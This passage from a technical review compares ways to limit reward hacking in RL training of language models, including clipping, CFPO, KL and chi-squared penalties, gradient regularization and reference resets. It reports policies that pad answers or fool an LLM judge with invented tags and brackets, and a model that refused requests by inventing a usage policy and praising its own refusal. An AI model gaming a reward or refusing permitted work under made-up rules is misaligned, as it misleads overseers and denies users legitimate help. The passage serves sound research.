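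| Model | GRPO, 4 passes | CFPO, 4 passes | GRPO, 8 passes | CFPO, 8 passes | GRPO, 16 passes | CFPO, 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 55.8% | 57.4% | 12.0% | 53.0% | 7.4% | 38.0% |
| 3B base | 64.8% | 61.6% | 46.2% | 59.4% | 22.0% | 60.4% |
| 7B base | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 0.2% | 20.6% |
| 1.5B instruct | 54.4% | 53.4% | 37.0% | 52.4% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 3B instruct | 61.2% | 67.4% | 45.0% | 66.0% | 8.0% | 55.8% |
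| 7B instruct | 77.4% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 8.0% | 75.8% |

CFPO tolerated much more reuse. With 16 passes, GRPO collapsed in every model, while CFPO kept most of its accuracy in four of the six. The exceptions were the smallest and largest base models, so the quadratic penalty didn't completely remove the instability.

CFPO did not reach a higher peak, though. For every model, the two methods' best MATH-500 results across all numbers of passes were within four points of each other. A developer who made only two or four passes would have gained little by switching to CFPO.

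On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, CFPO often did clearly worse than GRPO. With four passes, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 57.0% of the problems after CFPO and 72.9% after GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 66.1% and 76.2%, and its instruct version solved 83.9% and 90.6%. With 16 passes, the smallest base model's accuracy fell to 2.0% under CFPO, though it still solved 38.0% of MATH-500.

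Çağatan and colleagues found that base models trained with CFPO more often left answers incomplete or switched to the wrong language, and also scored lower on AlpacaEval. They concluded that CFPO had taught the models less about following instructions, not that it had damaged their reasoning. Neither method was consistently better on the other two benchmarks, which test competition problems and graduate-level science questions.

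The remaining 32 runs used a different training program, which could also split a large batch into smaller ones. Splitting the batch into as many as eight parts didn't cause a collapse by itself, but making around eight passes over it did. The two effects added up, so GRPO was stable with four passes over a whole batch but could collapse when the program also split the batch. CFPO stayed more stable and lost entropy more slowly.

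The reward in these runs came from checking answers, and the collapsed policies lost both reward and accuracy, so the results are about stability, not reward hacking.

### Did the penalty prevent hacking or only delay it?

In the chat experiment, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off with clipping, while with CFPO it rose more slowly and almost in a straight line until the end. We would expect this pattern if CFPO had only slowed training. Its final policy may have been at a stage that the clipped policy had passed much earlier, before padding became dominant. The paper compares only final models, so it doesn't show how the clipped policy performed at that stage.

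This explanation is plausible because the penalty weakens updates inside the trust region as well as outside it. The reasoning runs are consistent with it too. GRPO learned faster at first, and the weaker GSM8K results for CFPO suggest that CFPO had also been slower to learn something useful.

CFPO matched the clipped models' raw win rates and Arena-Hard scores, so it had not simply learned less of everything, which fits less well with a pure delay. But if these judges also favour long answers, a shorter, better answer could earn the same score as a longer, worse one, and an early checkpoint from the clipped run might also have earned the same score this way.

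In the reasoning runs that varied how batches were split, the KL divergence between successive policies was about the same for GRPO and CFPO, even though GRPO's reward rose faster. The two methods may therefore have differed more in which tokens they changed than in how far they moved the policy overall. SPO's penalty is strongest on tokens whose ratios have moved the most, which tend to be rare.

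In their experiments with DRPO, Yao and colleagues tried a version that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's trust region, leaving updates inside it at full strength. It performed about as well as the full method, which suggests that weakening the updates inside the region wasn't necessary for stability. Training a similar version of CFPO against the same reward model as the original would show whether weakening those updates was necessary for reducing padding.

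The paper also omits two simpler checks. One is to plot the clipped policy's length-controlled win rate against its reward at several earlier checkpoints, which would show whether it had ever matched CFPO's final result. The other is to run clipping with lower learning rates, which would show whether any slower method could have done as well. The paper has no separate gold reward model to track quality during training, and it doesn't compare the policies at matched proxy reward or matched KL divergence from the reference model.

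The chat result also lacks a close replication. The SPO runs in the DRPO paper used mathematics with rule-based rewards and a different threshold, so their instability doesn't contradict it. Çağatan and colleagues leave open whether CFPO's cautious updates would still help in larger models and longer runs, or would become too restrictive. Longer runs would reveal more about reward hacking than larger models would, because CFPO's reward was still climbing when training stopped, and its answers might have started to get longer too.

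## Does a penalty for leaving the starting model prevent hacking?

Unlike limits on each update, a reference penalty can hold a hack's frequency steady however long training lasts, because it penalizes distance from a fixed model. That frequency may still be high, depending on how much extra reward the hack earns, how rare it was in the reference model and how strong the penalty is.

### Where the policy settles

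The usual objective subtracts a multiple *β* of the KL divergence from the average reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control from the 2000s, which researchers adapted to language models in 2019.

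The best policy has a simple formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when the policy equals *π*\*, so the optimum is *π*\*. It reweights responses just as one update with an ideal step penalty does, but the factors don't accumulate because the reference model stays fixed.

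Suppose a hack scores 5 points more than an honest answer. If it makes up 1% of the reference model's responses and *β* is 1, its weight is 0.01 × *e*⁵, or 1.48, against 0.99 for honest answers. Hacks then make up 60% of responses at the optimum. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Penalty strength *β* | Final share of a hack that starts at 1% | Final share of a hack that starts at one in a million |
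|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 2.2% |

The penalty is very effective against the rarer hack. With clipping alone, a token's probability could rise from one in a million to one half in 72 batches, but a reference penalty with *β* = 1 would keep this hack below one response in 5,000 indefinitely. The penalty fails if the hack's reward is high enough. If its lead were 20 points instead of 5, the rarer hack would eventually appear in 99.8% of responses.

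The formula applies equally to good and bad responses. An unusually good answer that starts at 1% and scores 5 points higher also ends up at 60% with *β* = 1 and at 11% with *β* = 2. The penalty favors good answers over hacks with similar scores only if the hacks are rarer in the reference model.

When hacks and correct answers earn exactly the same reward, even a weak reference penalty could help. At the optimum, they keep the proportions they had in the reference model, as they would with an ideal step penalty. But if noise or shared weights shift the policy, a step penalty then measures change from the shifted policy, while a reference penalty still pulls the policy towards the original proportions. A reference penalty would have opposed the spread of hacks in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, though a real model may be unable to reach the optimum.

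Choosing *β* is the difficult part, because without a measure of true quality, a developer can't tell which value stops the policy near peak true quality. Each value determines how far the policy moves along the path from the reference model to the policy with the highest proxy reward, which fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that the penalty acted like early stopping.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

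PPO training for language models traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while each token receives a penalty of *β* times the difference between its log-probabilities under the current policy and the reference model. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes. According to *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO does this to keep the penalty out of the advantage calculation.

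A penalty in the reward becomes part of the advantage, so when clipping removes a token from the gradient, it also removes the effect of that token's penalty. GRPO's loss puts the penalty outside the clipped term, so the penalty still contributes to the gradient for a token whose ratio is outside the clipping range.

The placement also affects how programs estimate the gradient. For a sampled token with probability *p* under the current policy and *p*_ref under the reference model, GRPO's usual estimate of the divergence is

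$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p} - 1$$

The average of this penalty over tokens sampled from the current policy is exactly the KL divergence, but differentiating the penalty doesn't give the gradient of the KL divergence. Differentiating it multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by 1 − *p*_ref/*p*. The correct factor is ln(*p*/*p*_ref), plus a constant whose contribution averages to zero.

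| Token's probability | Factor from the usual estimate | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|
| Rose from 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| Fell from 0.5 to 0.01 | −49 | −3.9 |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model report, attributes unstable training to the second kind of case, in which the estimate gives far too much weight to tokens that have become rare. It fixes this by multiplying the estimate by the probability ratio before differentiating, which makes the gradient correct on average.

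The first case matters more for reward hacking. The factor never exceeds 1, however far a token's probability rises above its reference value, so the uncorrected penalty only weakly discourages new behaviour. On average, it follows the gradient of the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference model to the policy, which mainly penalizes a policy for no longer doing what the reference model does and penalizes new behaviour less.

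In the earlier example, treat the choice between hacking and answering honestly as a single token. With fresh samples and advantages that GRPO has not divided by the standard deviation, the hack's probability *p* settles where

$$5\,p(1-p) = \beta\,(p - 0.01)$$

The solution is 80% for *β* = 1 and 61% for *β* = 2, while the correct gradient gives 60% and 11%. Two training programs with the same listed coefficient can therefore differ greatly in how well they protect against hacking.

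### Rare responses with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a small KL divergence from the reference model does not limit a policy's average reward if the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a reward above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. For any such reward, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

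The proof builds a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives a response with an enormous reward. Take responses with rewards above some high threshold *t*, and raise their total probability to *c*/*t*, where *c* is a constant. The average reward rises by at least about *c*, because a response worth more than *t* now appears in a fraction *c*/*t* of cases. The KL divergence is roughly

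$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(\text{reward} > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The calculation below compares a heavy tail, *P* = *t*⁻³, with a light one, *P* = *e*⁻ᵗ, for *c* = 10:

| Threshold *t* | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
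| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

The average reward rises by about 15 points in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed one. If the extreme rewards are scoring errors and true quality has a light tail, average quality stays close to the reference model's, because almost all the responses are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this rise in reward with little change in quality "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

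The theorem covers language models because adding a given token to a text always has the same result and the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't assume that error and quality are independent. It proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed *β* would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They are more worried about programs that adjust *β* to hold the divergence at a target, since the policy could then gain reward most easily by making rare hacks more extreme and letting the quality of ordinary responses fall. Training could also miss very rare hacks, because a response with a probability of one in a billion would probably not appear even once among the 5.3 million responses in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.

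To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, they tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed, which means light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

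Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so another test searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence for Starling scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used the sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models are old and small by current standards. Scores from a judge that grades from 0 to 9 can't have a heavy tail, because they are bounded.

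Light tails alone don't make the penalty sufficient. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as *β* approaches zero, so overoptimization never occurs. But Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, and open reward models seem to have light tails, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent in practice.

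In one example, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is exact for responses whose quality is above 1 or below −1, but has a normal error with variance 4 for the mediocre ones in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. Yet among responses with extremely high rewards, average quality falls back to zero, because a large positive error on a mediocre response is far more common than an outstanding response. Ordinary dependence between errors and quality is therefore a more immediate problem for reference penalties than heavy tails.

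### A penalty that grows faster than KL

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so it increases slowly as a rare response becomes common. The *chi-squared divergence* depends on the factor itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. Other papers leave out the factor of one half.

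Replacing KL divergence with this penalty changes the optimum from exponential to linear. As long as no response's probability reaches zero,

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where *r̄* is the reference model's average reward. In the earlier example, *r̄* is 0.05, so with *β* = 1 the hack's probability rises from 1% to 0.01 × (1 + 4.95), or about 6%, where the KL penalty gave 60%. Without the factor of one half in the definition, it would rise to only 3.5%.

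That comparison flatters chi-squared, because equal coefficients don't mean equally strong penalties. A KL penalty with *β* = 2.7 would also hold the hack at 6%. The two penalties differ in a way that tuning can't remove only when there are more than two kinds of response. Suppose the reference model gives ordinary answers 79% of the time, good answers 20% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. Choose the coefficients so that both penalties allow about the same share of hacks:

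| Response | Reward | Reference model | KL penalty, *β* = 2.5 | Chi-squared penalty, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 79% | 60% | 43% |
| Good | 2 | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| Hack | 5 | 1% | 6% | 6% |

With the same number of hacks, the chi-squared penalty produces many more good answers than the KL penalty. If a good answer is truly worth 2, an ordinary one 0 and a hack −10, average quality is 0.30 in the reference model, 0.12 with the KL penalty and about 0.47 with chi-squared. But this advantage depends on hacks being rarer than good answers in the reference model. If 1% of its answers were brilliant and 20% were hacks, the chi-squared penalty would raise the share of hacks to 51%.

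Under the linear formula, average true quality changes by the covariance between quality and reward among the reference model's responses, divided by *β*. So optimizing any proxy that correlates positively with quality on a prompt raises average quality on that prompt, as long as the penalty is strong enough to keep every probability above zero. KL penalties have this property only in the limit of very small changes.

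### A bound for correlated proxies

The paper *Correlated Proxies*, which defines hacking as doing worse than a base policy, develops this condition into a general bound. It calls a reward a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy produces. Let *ρ* be that correlation. Measure the gain in proxy reward, *G*_proxy, and the gain in true reward, *G*_true, in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

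$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with the chi-squared divergence defined without the one half. If *ρ* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the divergence is 1, true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. A developer who could estimate *ρ* and the divergence could check this without measuring the trained policy's true reward, though estimating *ρ* itself requires true rewards for some of the base policy's responses.

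The divergence in the bound compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, this is the same as comparing the policies' response probabilities. For an agent that acts in an environment, small changes in its choices can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's choices but took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

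*Correlated Proxies* tested the penalties in five environments, with five random seeds each. The proxy in the traffic simulation was average speed, which the trained policy raised by blocking highway on-ramps. The tomato-watering robot could stand in a sprinkler, where every plant seemed to be watered. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. Higher numbers are better in every row:

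| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

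For the language model, using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. The true reward fell by 7.2 points without a penalty, but rose by 0.44 with the KL penalty and by 0.57 with the chi-squared penalty. That 0.13-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied less. The clearer advantages in the insulin and pandemic simulations came mainly from comparing the states that the policies reached. Comparing states could also matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, but the paper didn't test them.

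The table shows each penalty at the coefficient that gave the highest true reward. Most developers can't choose a coefficient this way. Chi-squared penalties also tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which may be more useful in practice than their small lead at the best setting.

### The chi-squared penalty without a reward model

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to *offline* training, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and generates no new responses. The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It rearranges the formula for the KL optimum to express a response's reward as *β* ln(*π*/*π*_ref) plus a constant, then trains the policy directly so that these implied rewards predict the raters' choices. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes one line, replacing the logarithm with

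$$\phi(z) = z + \ln z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This corresponds to the sum of a chi-squared penalty and a KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty limits overoptimization, and the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the rearrangement requires.

The argument for penalizing chi-squared divergence (χ²) is that it bounds the reward model's average error. If the average squared error on the reference model's responses is *e*², the average error under another policy is at most about *e* times √(1 + χ²). KL divergence doesn't give such a bound, because a policy can shift toward a few responses with large scoring errors while its KL divergence stays low.

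Huang and colleagues proved that with *n* preference pairs, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(*C*/*n*). *C* is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence between the comparison policy and the reference model, so it is smaller when the data cover that policy better. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, which may be one that exploits gaps in the data. The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are bounded and that the model can represent the ideal policy. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so it is of little use for estimating how much data a real model needs.

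They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts from Reddit, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline:

| *β* | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much less sensitive to long training and a weak penalty. It did not clearly reach a higher peak, since the best results for the two methods differ by less than the standard errors. Comparing rows at equal *β* also overstates its advantage, because χPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same coefficient. And in offline training, the policy can't sample a hack and reinforce it as it does under PPO or GRPO, so these results don't carry over directly.

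### Stronger penalties in recent experiments

Two studies from 2026 varied the strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries, using a reward model to score them and a version of GRPO without its normalization terms. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference model but also restricted its exploration. None of them matched the peak gold reward of the paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable. The paper describes the KL penalty as controlling how far the policy moves, and its own method as controlling the direction.

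*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from the penalty with LLM judges. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used GRPO to train policies against them. With a judge that gave its score without reasoning first, the policy's training reward rose while the gold judge's score fell. They tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but hacking was similar at all of them, so they left the penalty out of their main experiments.

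Those weights may have been too low. GRPO's normalized advantages are typically around 1, but with its usual estimate of the penalty, a weight of 0.1 limits the penalty's push against a token whose probability is rising to at most 0.1. In the single-token example, that combination would leave hacks at 99% of responses. If Liu and colleagues' program used this estimate, their result shows that weak penalties don't help, but not how a weight ten times as large would affect hacking and learning.

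In their main experiments, which used no penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against judges that reasoned before scoring. It learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge also gave these responses high scores. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The original model presumably produced such responses very rarely, so a reference penalty should be most effective against them, provided it is strong relative to the reward.

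### Which recipes keep the penalty

Training recipes for mathematics and programming increasingly omit the reference penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. This argument is reasonable when a program checks answers, because there is less scoring error to guard against and a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Smaller studies also omit the penalty. For example, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) set *β* to zero and rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for format.

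Leaving out the penalty has drawbacks even if the reward is accurate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that without the penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the policy from forgetting other abilities. Program checks can also be incomplete. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, the check covered only the end of the answer.

DeepSeek kept the penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* but varied its strength by subject, finding that mathematics did better with a weak penalty or none, while other domains benefited from different strengths. Training also used a generative reward model to grade some answers against rubrics, but the report doesn't list the penalty used with it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes its reinforcement learning as following well-established practice and credits the gains almost entirely to better data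 and training environments. That description doesn't show whether the training used a reference penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the reference penalty risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or an LLM judge. Some developers of such systems now add penalties for particular behaviours. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. They then had a language model read the policy's responses at intervals and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. A judge applied these penalties to every later response. Training could continue for longer, and the benchmark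 results improved. Unlike a reference penalty, these penalties don't discourage harmless changes, but they work only against hacks that the language model recognizes.

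## Do flatter solutions, moving reference models and bounded rewards do better?

A reference penalty discourages useful changes along with hacks. Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which penalizes the length of the policy gradient to steer the policy towards responses that the reward model scores accurately. This method beat a KL penalty in their main experiments with reward models and LLM judges. Moving the reference model during training also worked well, at least for summaries. Other researchers bounded the reward itself. With PPO, this prevented most of the collapse after the peak but did not raise the peak.

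### Hacks as sharp peaks

Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks with one odd arrangement of tags, but low marks if a tag is missing. The reward around a good answer should be flatter, because the answer should keep most of its score when the policy rewords it slightly.

Suppose two responses are so similar that their true rewards differ by at most *d*. If the reward model puts their scores more than *K* points apart, with *K* greater than *d*, it is too confident about which one a rater would prefer. Let *P* be the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair. The reward model's average loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

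$$2P\,\big[\sigma(K) - \sigma(d)\big]^2, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If 10% of pairs have true rewards within 0.1 of each other but scores more than 2 points apart, the excess is at least 0.025.

The remaining step is to show that such pairs are rare at a *flat* optimum, where small changes to the weights barely lower the reward. Ackermann and colleagues treat a response as a point in a continuous space, drawn from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the weights. They assume that changing the weights can move the centre in any direction, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually. Under these assumptions, if small changes to the weights barely lower the reward, small changes to the response barely lower it either, so nearby responses get similar scores.

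Language models don't meet these assumptions exactly. Text is discrete, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it in the model's internal representations, where responses with similar meanings should be close together. But they concede that the true reward may not change gradually in mathematics, where changing the final answer from 24 to 23 can make a correct response wrong.

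The argument also covers only errors that come from sharp peaks. If a reward model adds one point for every 100 tokens, ten extra tokens change the score by only 0.1. Similar responses therefore get similar scores, but the policy can still gain reward by padding. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour a flat but wrong optimum, and could even cause hacking in that case. They did not observe this and know of no proxy reward with such an optimum. However, a steady bias towards length seems like a possible example, and hacks increased under gradient regularization in one of Moya and colleagues' simulations.

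### Following the gradient from slightly worse weights

Gradient regularization maximizes the average proxy reward *J* minus a penalty:

$$J(\theta) - \lambda\, \lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

Computing the exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, so the program compares two ordinary gradients instead. With the loss defined as minus the average reward, each update has four steps:

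1. Compute the gradient of the loss, *g*₁, at the current weights *θ*.
2. Move the weights temporarily to *θ* + *hg*₁, where *h* is a small number such as 0.001. This makes the policy slightly worse.
3. Compute the gradient *g*₂ at the new weights, using the same responses.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with *g*₁ + (*λ*/*h*)(*g*₂ − *g*₁).

The two gradients differ greatly where the slope changes quickly, as it does near a sharp peak. In the mathematics experiments, *λ* and *h* were both 0.001, so *g*₁ cancels out and the update uses only *g*₂. This is close to sharpness-aware minimization, an older method for finding flat solutions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies that method to language models for a different purpose, to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing the range of a model's answers.

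The penalty is zero at the top of every peak, sharp or broad, because the gradient vanishes there. It can therefore discourage sharp peaks only before the policy reaches the top, by penalizing steep climbs. Neither the penalty nor its strength depends on how far the policy is from the old policy or the reference model.

Computing the second gradient adds little to training time. In one set of runs, generating a batch of responses took 7.4 seconds, while the update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularization and 0.06 without.

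### Results with a reward model

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for chat models. GPT-4.1-nano labelled the pairs used to train the reward models. It later judged the policies' answers against reference answers, so its preferences defined true quality. In the table, "resets" means a KL penalty that periodically replaces its reference model with the current policy.

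| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers used win rates measured during training to stop each run early, so the table compares the policies near their peaks. This comparison would show little benefit from a method that only delayed the decline.

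They repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the first fine-tuning and the reward model. These are the win rates, with the training time up to the stopping point:

| Repeat | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% (30 minutes) | 22.3% (33 minutes) | 28.3% (22 minutes) |
| 2 | 27.6% (41 minutes) | 27.1% (35 minutes) | 29.2% (9 minutes) |
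| 3 | 38.5% (20 minutes) | 42.4% (15 minutes) | 40.2% (17 minutes) |

Gradient regularization beat the fixed KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in every repeat and reached its stopping point sooner, so slower training can't explain its lead. It used a higher learning rate, but the researchers had tuned the rate for each method. Resets did best in the third repeat, which had the most accurate reward model. The quality of the reward model and starting policy mattered more than the choice of penalty, since every method did at least 10 points better in the third repeat than in the second.

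### An LLM judge fooled by brackets and tags

The largest differences came from the experiments on GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was no bigger than the larger of the two policies. It was given the correct answer in its prompt and graded correctness from 1 to 5. The training program rescaled this grade to at most 2 points and added up to 3 points for following the required format, so a policy could earn more from formatting than from correctness.

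Without regularization, the policy learned to write excessive brackets and invent new HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The researchers also trained policies with a rule-based check as the reward in place of the judge. The table shows accuracy according to the answer key:

| Method | 0.5 billion, LLM judge | 1.5 billion, LLM judge | 0.5 billion, rule-based | 1.5 billion, rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
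| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

With the judge, the larger model's score fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularization but rose to 67.8% with gradient regularization, about 8 points below the best result with the rule-based reward. The larger model's figures come from single runs, while the smaller model's are averages over three random seeds. The smaller model's standard deviations with the judge were 1.7 to 3.8 points, so gradient regularization's lead over the KL penalty on that model is unlikely to be chance.

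The comparison may have put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. The researchers kept its strength at 0.05, a value carried over from earlier experiments without tuning. They also put the penalty in the loss, using their training library's standard estimate. If that is GRPO's usual estimate, the penalty's push against a token whose probability is rising never exceeds 0.05, which is weak when the reward can reach 5 points. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularization either, but they tried two learning rates for it. The evidence that some regularization helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for gradient regularization's 12-point lead over the KL penalty.

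Even the rule-based reward allowed mild hacking. The unregularized policies concentrated on the easier formatting points, while gradient regularization gave slightly worse formatting but more correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues also saw the unregularized policy get worse at hard competition problems while still improving on easy ones. They count this as reward hacking, although it could just as well be forgetting.

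Using a better judge is an alternative to regularization. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularization against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge matched one trained without regularization against a 4-billion-parameter judge. Training took 84 minutes with regularization and 88 minutes with the larger judge.

None of these experiments tested clipping, because the program made only one update per batch. The "no regularization" baseline was therefore unclipped, and we can't tell from these results whether gradient regularization would beat clipping in training that reuses batches. All the runs capped the overall length of the gradient, a common safeguard separate from ratio clipping. This crude limit on the size of each update didn't stop the unregularized policy from hacking the judge.

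The gradient grew larger as hacking began, which fits the idea of a steep climb towards a sharp peak. Kim and Sim (2026) found similar evidence in image generation. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, they measured how far the reward fell when they altered a generated image slightly in the worst direction. Over the course of training, larger falls correlated with lower scores from two other preference models (−0.80 and −0.67). Both quantities drift during training, so they could correlate without one causing the other, but training on the lowest reward near each image also reduced hacking.

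That result may carry over only partly to language models. The image generator was trained using the reward model's gradient, which shows how to change an image to raise its score. PPO and GRPO use only the scores of the responses the language model writes, which makes narrow peaks harder to find.

### Moving the reference model

A *reference reset* replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The KL penalty then drops to zero and grows again as the policy moves away from that copy. Resetting after every update would make the penalty a step penalty, and never resetting would make it an ordinary reference penalty.

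With an ideal optimizer, the effects of successive rounds accumulate as they do under a step penalty, so *k* rounds produce the same policy as a fixed reference model with a penalty of *β*/*k*. Take the earlier hack, which starts at 1% of responses and scores 5 points more than an honest answer. With *β* = 5, it makes up 2.7% of responses after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. In theory, then, when the reference model is reset each round, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it ends up from where it started.

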